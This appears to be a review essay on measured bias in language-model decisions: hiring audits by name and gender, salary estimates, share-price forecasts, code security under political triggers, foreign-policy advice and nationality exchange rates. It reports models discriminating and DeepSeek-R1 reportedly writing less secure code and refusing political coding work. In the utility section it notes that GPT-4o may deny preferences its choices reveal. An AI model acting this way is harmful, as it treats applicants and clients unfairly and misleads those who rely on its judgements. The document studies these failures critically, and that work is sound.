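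Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies, usually four pairs per job. One application in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for other differences between the applications, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black applicants' contact rate.

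The gap varied widely between companies, and the most biased fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) quotes a smaller human gap from the same experiment, 1.6 points, and describes it as the gap within employers. The main article by Kline and colleagues contains no such average. In that article, 1.6 is a measure of how much the gap varies between companies (by one method), the racial gap among applicants with one particular profile, and the penalty for white applicants who listed an LGBTQ club. The 2.1-point figure already compares applicants within employers, because both members of a pair applied for the same job. When Kline and colleagues estimated the gap separately at 103 of the companies, the average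 was 1.9 points.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues had 14 models from eight developers act as employers. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of candidates, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

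Positive numbers in this table favour White-coded names or men. Negative numbers favour Black-coded names or women.

| Model | Share advanced (race test) | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
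| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(ns = not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

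GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White-coded names and men. None of the later models significantly favoured either. Nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black-coded names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, advancing women about a quarter more often than men.

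To see how the race gap arises, take GPT-3.5. It gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs, and these contribute nothing to the gap. It advanced only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, with 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from this:

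(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This gap is about the same as the 2.1-point gap among human employers. Comparing it with 1.6 points would wrongly suggest that it is larger. But GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of candidates, while the employers contacted 24%. A White-coded name raised the odds of advancing by about 30% with GPT-3.5 and by about 12% with the employers. By that measure, GPT-3.5 favored White-coded names more strongly, though it screened out few candidates overall.

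A model can have a gap near zero and still make many unequal decisions. GPT-5.4 mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did, but 871 favoured the White-coded name and 904 the Black-coded one. GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case, because in more than 40% of the pairs where it advanced the White-coded candidate, it rejected an identical candidate with a Black-coded name. It did the reverse about equally often. Neither group loses overall, but individual applicants still lose interviews because of their names.

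Some of these reversals may be random. Gao and colleagues set the models to always pick the most probable answer and treat the results as fixed, but identical requests can still produce different answers under this setting. GPT-oss-120b also advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the postings and instructions were the same. The paper does not explain this difference, which makes the model's results less reliable.

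### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for White applicants from its pretraining text, and that later post-training pushed models past neutrality and then, in some cases, back toward it. This would fit the idea that biased training data produces biased decisions unless the developer intervenes, but it would also mean the intervention can create a new bias.

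Their experiment does not test this explanation. It included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, so the researchers can't tell whether favouring White-coded names was typical of that generation or peculiar to that model. Later models also differ from GPT-3.5 in size and training text. The two Llama models, which Meta released within months of each other, had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, so release date is not the only factor.

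The researchers also report that models favouring Black-coded names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign that something in post-training causes both preferences. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is about 0.3. Without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07, so the race and gender gaps are almost uncorrelated among the later models.

Other tests of GPT-3.5 have given different results. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, cite the JobFair benchmark, in which GPT-3.5 rated men lower than women in every industry tested, whereas Gao and colleagues found the opposite. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of a few early models that detected no racial or gender bias, though its résumés differed in more than the name. The task seems to affect even the direction of the bias, so GPT-3.5's "yes" and "no" answers are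 weak evidence of what it learned from its training text.

The one-word format may increase the effect of a name. Qwen's preference for China in conflict scenarios shrank when it explained its reasoning first, and a hiring manager might also ask the model for a reason. The advertisements in this test gave only the company, job title, location and date, so the model had no stated requirements to compare with the candidate's record. More detail doesn't necessarily remove the bias, though. When other researchers added realistic context, they found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

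A better test would be to give the same pairs to base models and their chat versions, as Bladon and Bent did with conflicts between countries. If only the base models favoured White-coded names, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference.

### Japanese résumés and Indian surnames

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. They had Claude convert 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*, and put 12 male and 12 female first names on each, always with the surname Sato. Five models rated the candidates in Japanese, from 1 to 10, for jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse.

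Women scored 0.162 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.121 to 0.203. The ratings were whole numbers, so this is equivalent to one extra point in about every six evaluations. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference relative to the variation in its ratings, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B's preference was not statistically significant.

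The preference appeared in all four jobs and was strongest for secretaries. It extended to traditionally male roles, so these models were not simply matching each gender to its usual job. But the résumés were translated from a Western dataset, so they test the Japanese language and format more than Japanese careers.

Evidence on caste is mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, in fields such as law, medicine and information technology. They kept the qualifications the same and varied names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes. They found "little or no bias" in any of the models. Among the earlier studies they cite, one found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, and another, which used interview transcripts, found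 no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

A sample of this size could miss a small effect on yes-or-no decisions. If each résumé appeared once with each kind of name, there would be 210 pairs. If the decisions differed within pairs as often as GPT-3.5's answers did in the test by Gao and colleagues, only about 12 pairs would differ. A split of eight favoring one kind of name and four favoring the other could easily be chance. Testing each résumé under many names, or using scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, would make a small effect easier to detect.

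Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model for a judgement, including a pass-or-fail decision, a numerical score, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of several. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two candidates, the order of their résumés significantly affected which one it chose.

An order effect harms no group if the order is random, but the order of résumés is often not random. An employer might sort them by surname, application date or score from an earlier round. If the software always shows the higher-scoring candidate first and the model favours whoever comes first, the comparison will tend to confirm the earlier score, including any bias in it. Roy and colleagues cite another 2026 audit, covering hiring, lending and triage, in which ties and order preferences were about as large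 as the demographic effects being measured.

### Equal treatment and unequal selection

Paired audits show whether a model treats identical candidates alike, but not how many people from each group it would select from real applicants, whose records differ. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) examined selection rates in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, using about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. They removed names and other personal details, had nine models score each candidate's fit, and counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection.

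The impact ratio compares groups by dividing the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American ones, a ratio of 0.774. It selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White ones. Eight of the nine models tested fell below 0.8 for race, but none did for gender.

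Since the models never saw a name, the differences must come from the rest of the résumé. They could reflect real differences in experience, or details, such as schools, that are associated with race but are weak evidence of ability. The study can't separate the two. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a hiring-software company, and conclude that its own product is both fairer and more accurate, so that comparison calls for caution.

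These results are compatible with a small preference for Black-coded names in a paired audit. A model can favour a Black applicant over a White applicant with an identical résumé and still select a smaller share of Black applicants, if their résumés on average contain fewer of the features it scores highly.

### Men's estimated pay

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested pay decisions in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from 24 occupational categories and made twelve versions of each, one male and one female for each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name, title and pronouns, in a clause about memberships and languages, and in a few descriptive phrases. For example, one HR administrator appears both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding"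 professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

Five models estimated an annual salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training, which makes ten combinations of model and role. When the models considered the whole profile, the average estimate was higher for men than for women in all ten. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. For scale, the European Union's pay transparency rules require a joint assessment when employers can't justify a gap of at least 5%. The fairness training in the senior role did not consistently narrow the gap.

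Differences between the six groups were much less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. The group differences are also hard to interpret because, in a separate check, the models identified the White versions as White in only 8% of their answers.

The main test can't show whether men's names or the wording raised the estimates, because both changed together. To separate them, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and tested the original versions alongside versions that combined male names with female-coded wording and female names with male-coded wording. They used only four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions, and "name" includes the title and pronouns.

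| Model and role | Male name | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, recruiter | −0.41% (ns) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o mini, senior expert | −0.19% (ns) | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45% (ns) | +1.51% | +1.96% |
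| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47% (ns) | +2.85% | +3.32% |

The name and wording effects add up to the total, apart from rounding. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, the name accounts for 1.47 of the 2.50 points, or 59%. The name's share is 36% for Llama and 32% for Mistral. The wording had a significant effect in all eight cases, but a man's name alone had one in only four.

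The wording effect may not be discrimination, because the male versions included phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", which describe experience that an employer might reasonably pay for. When the male and female versions in the main study happened to have the same leadership phrase, the gap remained positive in all ten combinations but was statistically clear in only six. However, Keita and colleagues cite research showing that letters of recommendation describe women in terms of warmth and men in terms of assertiveness. A model that sets higher pay for assertive wording would therefore produce a gender pay gap even if it was given no names.

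### Women for interviews, men for pay

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues changed only names, so their results should be compared with the effect of names on pay, not with the whole pay gap. GPT-4o mini advanced women more often, but a man's name did not significantly change its salary estimates. Its overall pay gap came from the wording. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both studies. The studies do differ on DeepSeek and Llama, which were more likely to interview women but gave higher salary estimates for men's names, at least in the recruiter role, though the two studies may have used different versions of these models.

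One possible reason is that deciding whether to interview someone is a judgement about what should happen, while estimating a salary can be a prediction of what the person is likely to earn. Developers have an obvious reason to train models not to discriminate in interview decisions. But women earn less than men in comparable jobs, so a model that learned this from its training text might predict a lower salary for a woman without rating her work any lower. Keita and colleagues gave the model no vacancy, employer or budget, which makes it more natural to treat the estimate as a prediction. If an employer then uses that prediction to set an offer, the existing pay gap will carry over into the next job.

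Whether a small bias is detectable also depends on the form of the answer. If a model estimates pay in dollars and lowers the figure by 1%, the difference will show up in an average over thousands of résumés. A yes-or-no decision changes only when the candidate is close to the model's threshold, so the same bias could go undetected there. This can explain why a bias appears in pay and not in interviews, but not why its direction reverses.

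Keita and colleagues did not test either explanation. They cite earlier work that compared three tasks and found the most bias in salary negotiation advice and a negligible amount in benchmark answers. To find the cause, researchers could give the same model the same résumés and ask for an interview decision, a prediction of the candidate's current pay and a recommended offer. If men had an advantage in the predicted pay but not in the offer, the model would be reflecting pay differences in the labour market without recommending them.

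The two biases would not cancel out. Suppose an employer used a model with DeepSeek-V3.1's interview gap and the 2.3% pay gap that Keita and colleagues found when DeepSeek acted as a recruiter. Out of 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men, it would interview about 471 women and 449 men, but every woman the employer hired could start on lower pay.

### Performance reviews, promotion and dismissal

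None of these studies had a model write a performance review, choose whom to promote or decide whom to dismiss. Keita and colleagues compare their study with earlier work on models, which covers résumé scores, interview choices, salaries, job recommendations and reference letters, but not these decisions. Results from hiring are an uncertain guide to how models would treat existing employees. An employee's record of results may leave a model less to infer from a name, but the employee's file also contains years of managers' comments, including any bias in them.

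Two of the other tests by Keita and colleagues come closest to measuring promotion decisions. They asked the models to list ten suitable jobs for each candidate, and the first suggestion was a managerial job slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. A model that recommended people for promotion might also favor men slightly. But the male-coded wording included leadership phrases, which may explain some or all of the difference.

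The researchers also had the models write a short recommendation for each candidate, which resembles part of a performance review. All five models used a larger share of warm adjectives for women and a larger share of assertive ones for men. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers removed the words that differed between the two versions of the résumé, which indicates that the models were largely repeating what they had read. In a company, the same process could carry a manager's wording into an official review and then into a promotion or pay decision, where nobody would recognize it as one manager's opinion.

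An audit of promotion and layoff decisions could use matched personnel files with the same targets, results and length of service. Researchers would change the name in one set and the wording of the manager's comments in another, as Keita and colleagues did with résumés. These decisions often require choosing between employees, and Roy and colleagues found that a model's choice in such comparisons depends on who comes first, so researchers would also have to run every comparison in both orders.

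## Decisions that turn on nationality, country or politics

What a model learned in training about the Chinese or American government is much more relevant when it values a foreign company or advises a government in a crisis than when it assesses a résumé for an ordinary job. But a model that describes China's government favourably may not favour Chinese companies. In a large test of share-price forecasts, the Chinese model was less favourable to Chinese companies than the American model was.

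### Forecasts for Chinese companies

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 to forecast the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The forecasts were for 31 December 2024, five or six months after the models' training text ended. The prompt gave each company's name and ticker, and told the model to act as a professional analyst without looking anything up. The models also wrote a short description of each business, and the researchers scored the description's tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words.

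ChatGPT's share price forecasts averaged 2.4 yuan more than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average actual price of 19.3 yuan. Its earnings forecasts were also higher and its descriptions more positive. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek's average price forecast was about 19.6 yuan, close to the actual average, and ChatGPT's was about 22, so the gap arose because ChatGPT's forecasts were too high. Both models were inaccurate on individual shares. DeepSeek's forecasts were off by nearly 9 yuan on average, and ChatGPT's average error was 12% larger.

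The paper also reports that ChatGPT's errors on earnings were 68% larger. I would not rely on that figure, because it implies that DeepSeek's average error was about 2.7 yuan a share when average earnings were about 0.6 yuan. A few extreme values could produce an average error that large.

ChatGPT was not simply the more cheerful model, since the two did not differ significantly on 5,844 American companies. Cao and colleagues call the pattern "foreign bias", the reverse of the home bias of human investors, who tend to prefer companies from their own country. They then changed the conditions to look for a cause:

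| Condition | Price gap, yuan | Earnings gap, yuan per share |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | +2.42 | +0.40 |
| Chinese companies also listed in the US | +1.68 | +0.18 |
| Prompts in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5 nano in place of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 |
| Web search allowed | +0.53 | +0.10 |
| Chinese news supplied in the prompt | −0.80 (ns) | +0.02 (ns) |

(ChatGPT's forecast minus DeepSeek's; ns = not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

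The most likely cause is news missing from the training data. Over two years, Chinese financial outlets published about 27 articles on the average company, compared with fewer than two in the American news database, and the Chinese articles were more often negative than positive. A model trained mostly on English text would therefore miss more bad news than good. When the researchers added summaries of the Chinese articles to the prompt, ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's barely changed. The direction of the gap between the two models' forecasts also depended on whether American outlets had missed good or bad news. For companies whose good news appeared almost only in Chinese outlets, ChatGPT's estimated forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower than DeepSeek's.

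The researchers infer that the news was absent from ChatGPT's training text, not just poorly learned. Their result doesn't establish this, because a model may follow the text in its prompt whatever it learned in training. The gap may reflect a more favorable view of Chinese business, but out-of-date figures could also have made ChatGPT's forecasts too high, because it had to supply each company's recent price and earnings from its training.

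Post-training seems a less likely cause. The two models did not differ significantly on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so the names alone did not cause the gap. However, this comparison would not detect a preference that both models share, and 100 companies is a small sample compared with nearly 5,000.

Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to political questions were almost always more favourable to China than GPT-4o's. In these forecasts, however, the same model was less favourable to Chinese companies than ChatGPT was. Prompting in Mandarin makes American models more favourable to China's government, but in the forecasts it narrowed the gap by about a third instead of widening it. Political questions and company forecasts probably draw on different parts of the training text. State-coordinated articles about the party system contain little about a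 machinery maker's debts, but the Chinese financial press does report them.

Other financial tasks can produce the opposite bias. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) had 22 models judge financial claims set in different regions. The models were generally more conservative about claims set in mainland China or elsewhere in Asia, and more optimistic about those set in the United States.

Human forecasts may have shifted in the same way as ChatGPT's. After ChatGPT's release, analysts at American brokerages became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts in China, mostly about companies whose bad news American outlets had missed. Cao and colleagues do not know which analysts used AI, and they present this only as a correlation.

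### Code for politically sensitive clients

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code in response to political triggers. The security of code has nothing to do with politics, so such an effect would be strong evidence that political bias affects a model's work. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells cybersecurity products, has a commercial interest in findings of this kind.

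Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the client in the system prompt, as in "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They ran every task five times with each of 121 wordings, which gave 250 responses per wording. A judge model rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 responses that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

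DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when the prompt described no client, and in 27.2% when the code was for the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It represents 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 independent responses, chance would produce an increase this large about 1.5% of the time for any one wording, or for about two wordings in 120. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst cases, because it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibetan clients of other kinds. Pooled results for every wording that mentions Tibet would be much stronger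 evidence.

The example also changes both the place and the type of system, so a fair comparison would use an industrial control system in an uncontroversial place. *SecDrift* (2026) tested how naming an industry affects the security of generated code. It found a difference of 4 percentage points between the best and worst sectors, even without any political cue.

The effect could also occur without Beijing's disapproval. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* gives earlier figures from CrowdStrike's testing, in which about 23% of ordinary responses were insecure or faulty, compared with more than 42% of those for the terrorist group Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 may write worse code for any client that its training connects with wrongdoing. For Falun Gong, that connection could come from Chinese state media or from post-training.

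CrowdStrike similarly suggests that the insecure code may be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party line. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write such code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Testing R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of the model, would be one way to check. If the extra flaws disappeared, political post-training would be a likely source.

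An independent attempt to repeat the result failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, all comparing prompts that contained politically sensitive wording with prompts that did not:

- The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two sensitive wordings, 20 tasks and five runs of each.
- The second asked the judge model a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw.
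- The third tested whether DeepSeek-R1 became worse at programming in general.
- The fourth used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that finds flaws with fixed rules and needs no judge model.

None of the approaches produced a noticeable difference, but the first could easily have missed one. It had 100 responses per wording, so a rise from 19% to 27% would have meant only eight more flawed programs. The judge also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive word, which left little room for an increase. The fourth approach does not use the judge and is better evidence against a large effect. gersonkroiz warns that the method may be why no difference was found, since CrowdStrike left out many details and the people repeating the test had no background in security.

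The baseline rate at which DeepSeek-R1 writes insecure code varies widely between tests. *SecDrift* found flaws in only 6 of the model's 327 programs, or 1.8%, though the model wrote code for just 43% of the prompts. Other tests put the baseline at 19% and 85%, so the choice of tasks and scoring changes the rate by far more than the eight percentage points that CrowdStrike attributes to the Tibetan client.

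*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user, instead of whom the code was for, and found no systematic effect on security flaws in code from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-oss-120b.

Refusals are a more visible way for politics to affect a model's work. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was only an apology. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without a filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. In the attempted replication, however, DeepSeek-R1 began refusing one set of tasks only after the prompt linked the client to "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

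Newer DeepSeek models also refuse political work, at least when the task is writing. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those involving the critical claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate fell by 55 percentage points, while ten of the nineteen models tested dropped by less than 10. V4 Pro also gives answers very favourable to China, so its refusals match the slant of its answers. But writing a critical text about Tiananmen is similar to answering a question about it, so this is limited evidence that bias in answers carries into other kinds of work.

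### Advice to governments

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested what models recommend to governments. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept its neighbour's refusal to renegotiate or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers put different countries into the scenarios to make 66,473 questions, all in English, for seven models from 2024.

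When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. Models also tended to recommend intervention abroad less often to China and Russia. They recommended cooperation to all five countries more than 75% of the time, but somewhat less often to Russia, China and India. The results were largely the same with only the scenarios that fitted all five countries.

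It is hard to say whom this favours. Advising China to hold back could reflect a view that Chinese force is less legitimate, or it could protect China from a damaging war. The models may also have learned from text that often presents American and British intervention as a normal option. Jensen and colleagues suggest training data and differences between political systems as possible reasons, but draw no firm conclusion.

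The developer's country explains little of the variation between models. Qwen2, the only Chinese model, was the most willing to recommend force to China, India and Russia as well as to the United States, so it seems to favor escalation whichever country it advises. With a third option available, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chose force 26 percentage points more often than Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly switched to recommending threats of force once that was an option. A government relying on such a model could get different advice depending on whether an official listed two options or three.

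Jensen and colleagues did not measure how the same models describe the five countries, so their results can't show whether models that describe a country favourably also give advice favourable to it. Bladon and Bent found a strong preference for China in a smaller and later Qwen model, but they asked which side had acted more justifiably, not what either side should do next.

### Lives weighed by nationality

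In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used large numbers of forced choices to estimate how much models value different people. They showed a model two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from two countries, and asked which "state of the world" it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome so that the scores predicted the model's choices as well as possible.

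For each nationality, they then fitted a curve relating utility *U* to the number of lives *N*:

*U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of one life and *a* measures how fast utility rises with more lives. Two groups are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If both nationalities have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

*N*₁ / *N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

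If the second nationality's *b* is higher by 2.3, ten lives of the first nationality count as much as one of the second when *a* = 1, and a hundred do when *a* = 0.5. A model that barely distinguishes saving 100 people from saving 1,000 has a low *a*, so even a mild preference between nationalities produces a very large exchange rate.

GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

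These numbers depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a forum discussion of this and later work, summarises experiments suggesting that models often picked the more welcome of two pieces of news rather than choosing whom to save. When one rerun with the published code stated that saving one group meant the other would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, though the order of the countries stayed the same. When researchers allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality.

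Mazeika accepts part of this criticism. In a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, he writes that the rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. The discussion also cites a later test in which "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" received very different values, though both terms describe the same people. That difference looks more like a response to the tone of the label than a stable valuation of the people.

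Mazeika and colleagues checked whether forced choices carry over to free text. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. This shows some consistency, but the test did not involve nationality, and naming a painting is very different from allocating a hospital bed.

The valuations also don't match a general preference for certain countries. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared how four models rank countries with a reference ranking. Every model placed the United States higher than the reference did in at least six of seven topic areas, and the models mostly placed China lower. GPT-4o's exchange rates placed China above the United States, though the tests may have used different models.

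### Cultural tone in job applications

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) moved from abstract preferences to a hiring task. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in culturally contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, without changing the content. Five models then rated 600 pairs of letters.

The preferences changed with details that should not matter. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the preference on three of the six cultural dimensions, as did casting the model as a career coach or applicant instead of a hiring manager. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected five.

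The letters varied in tone and did not state a nationality, so they are only indirect evidence about foreign applicants. An employer might also have a fair reason to prefer a letter that stresses teamwork. The result is more useful to anyone auditing how models treat nationality or party membership in hiring, lending or asylum cases, because a preference found with one form of question may disappear or reverse under the form an employer or official uses.

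### Whether slanted answers predict slanted decisions

DeepSeek-R1 allows the closest comparison because researchers have tested both its answers to political questions and its work on tasks. Its answers are strongly slanted. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it scored zero out of ten on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in both Chinese and English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found Chinese government framing in 78% of its Chinese-language answers to 32 sensitive prompts. Someone relying on that slant would have correctly predicted its refusals to help Falun Gong in CrowdStrike's test, but would have been wrong about Chinese companies. Whether the slant affects the security of the code it writes is unsettled.

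So the slant in a model's answers has been a better predictor of what it will refuse to write than of the judgements it makes. None of these studies found, across many models, that those with more slanted answers also made more slanted decisions.

Even for one model, the two measurements may come from different versions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive for China to DeepSeek-R1 and found that its answers diverged from those of a mostly Western group of models. The answers of a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not diverge, so a company using that copy would learn little from an audit of the original.

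A single score for a country can also hide opposite positions. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 4.3 scored +1.36 on American technology restrictions against China and −1.32 on China's alternatives to the dollar, but −0.07 overall. Someone who used only the overall score to predict Grok's advice on either dispute would expect no slant.

Bias can also enter after a model has made an accurate estimate. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which irrelevant cues changed models' recommendations while their stated probabilities stayed close to correct. Although the cues were not about countries, the experiment shows that checking only a model's probabilities can miss bias in its recommendations.

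## When a model replaces the human decision-maker

The harm a biased model does depends on how much authority an employer gives it. A manager may treat its output as one opinion among several. An employer may also let the model decide but require a person to approve the result, or let it act alone, as when software rejects an application and emails the applicant.

### How far employers have gone

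Most of the evidence is about hiring. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by the résumé-writing website MyPerfectResume in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone looked at them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a similar website, in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The surveys may have used different questions, and "up to 50%" could mean as little as 1%. "AI" can also mean older screening software, so neither survey shows how many employers use language models.

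A model's advice can, in practice, decide the outcome. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers by their performance in online games. The models only labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". But a position drew about 2,400 applications on average, far more than recruiters could read, so a "do not recommend" label probably ended most of the applications that received it.

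At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, software recommends 100 people from a CV database for each vacancy, and recruiters can use the list or skip it. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that recruiters skipped it for 37% of 58,765 vacancies. In a randomised study described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), an AI voice system conducted job interviews, but human recruiters evaluated the candidates and chose whom to hire.

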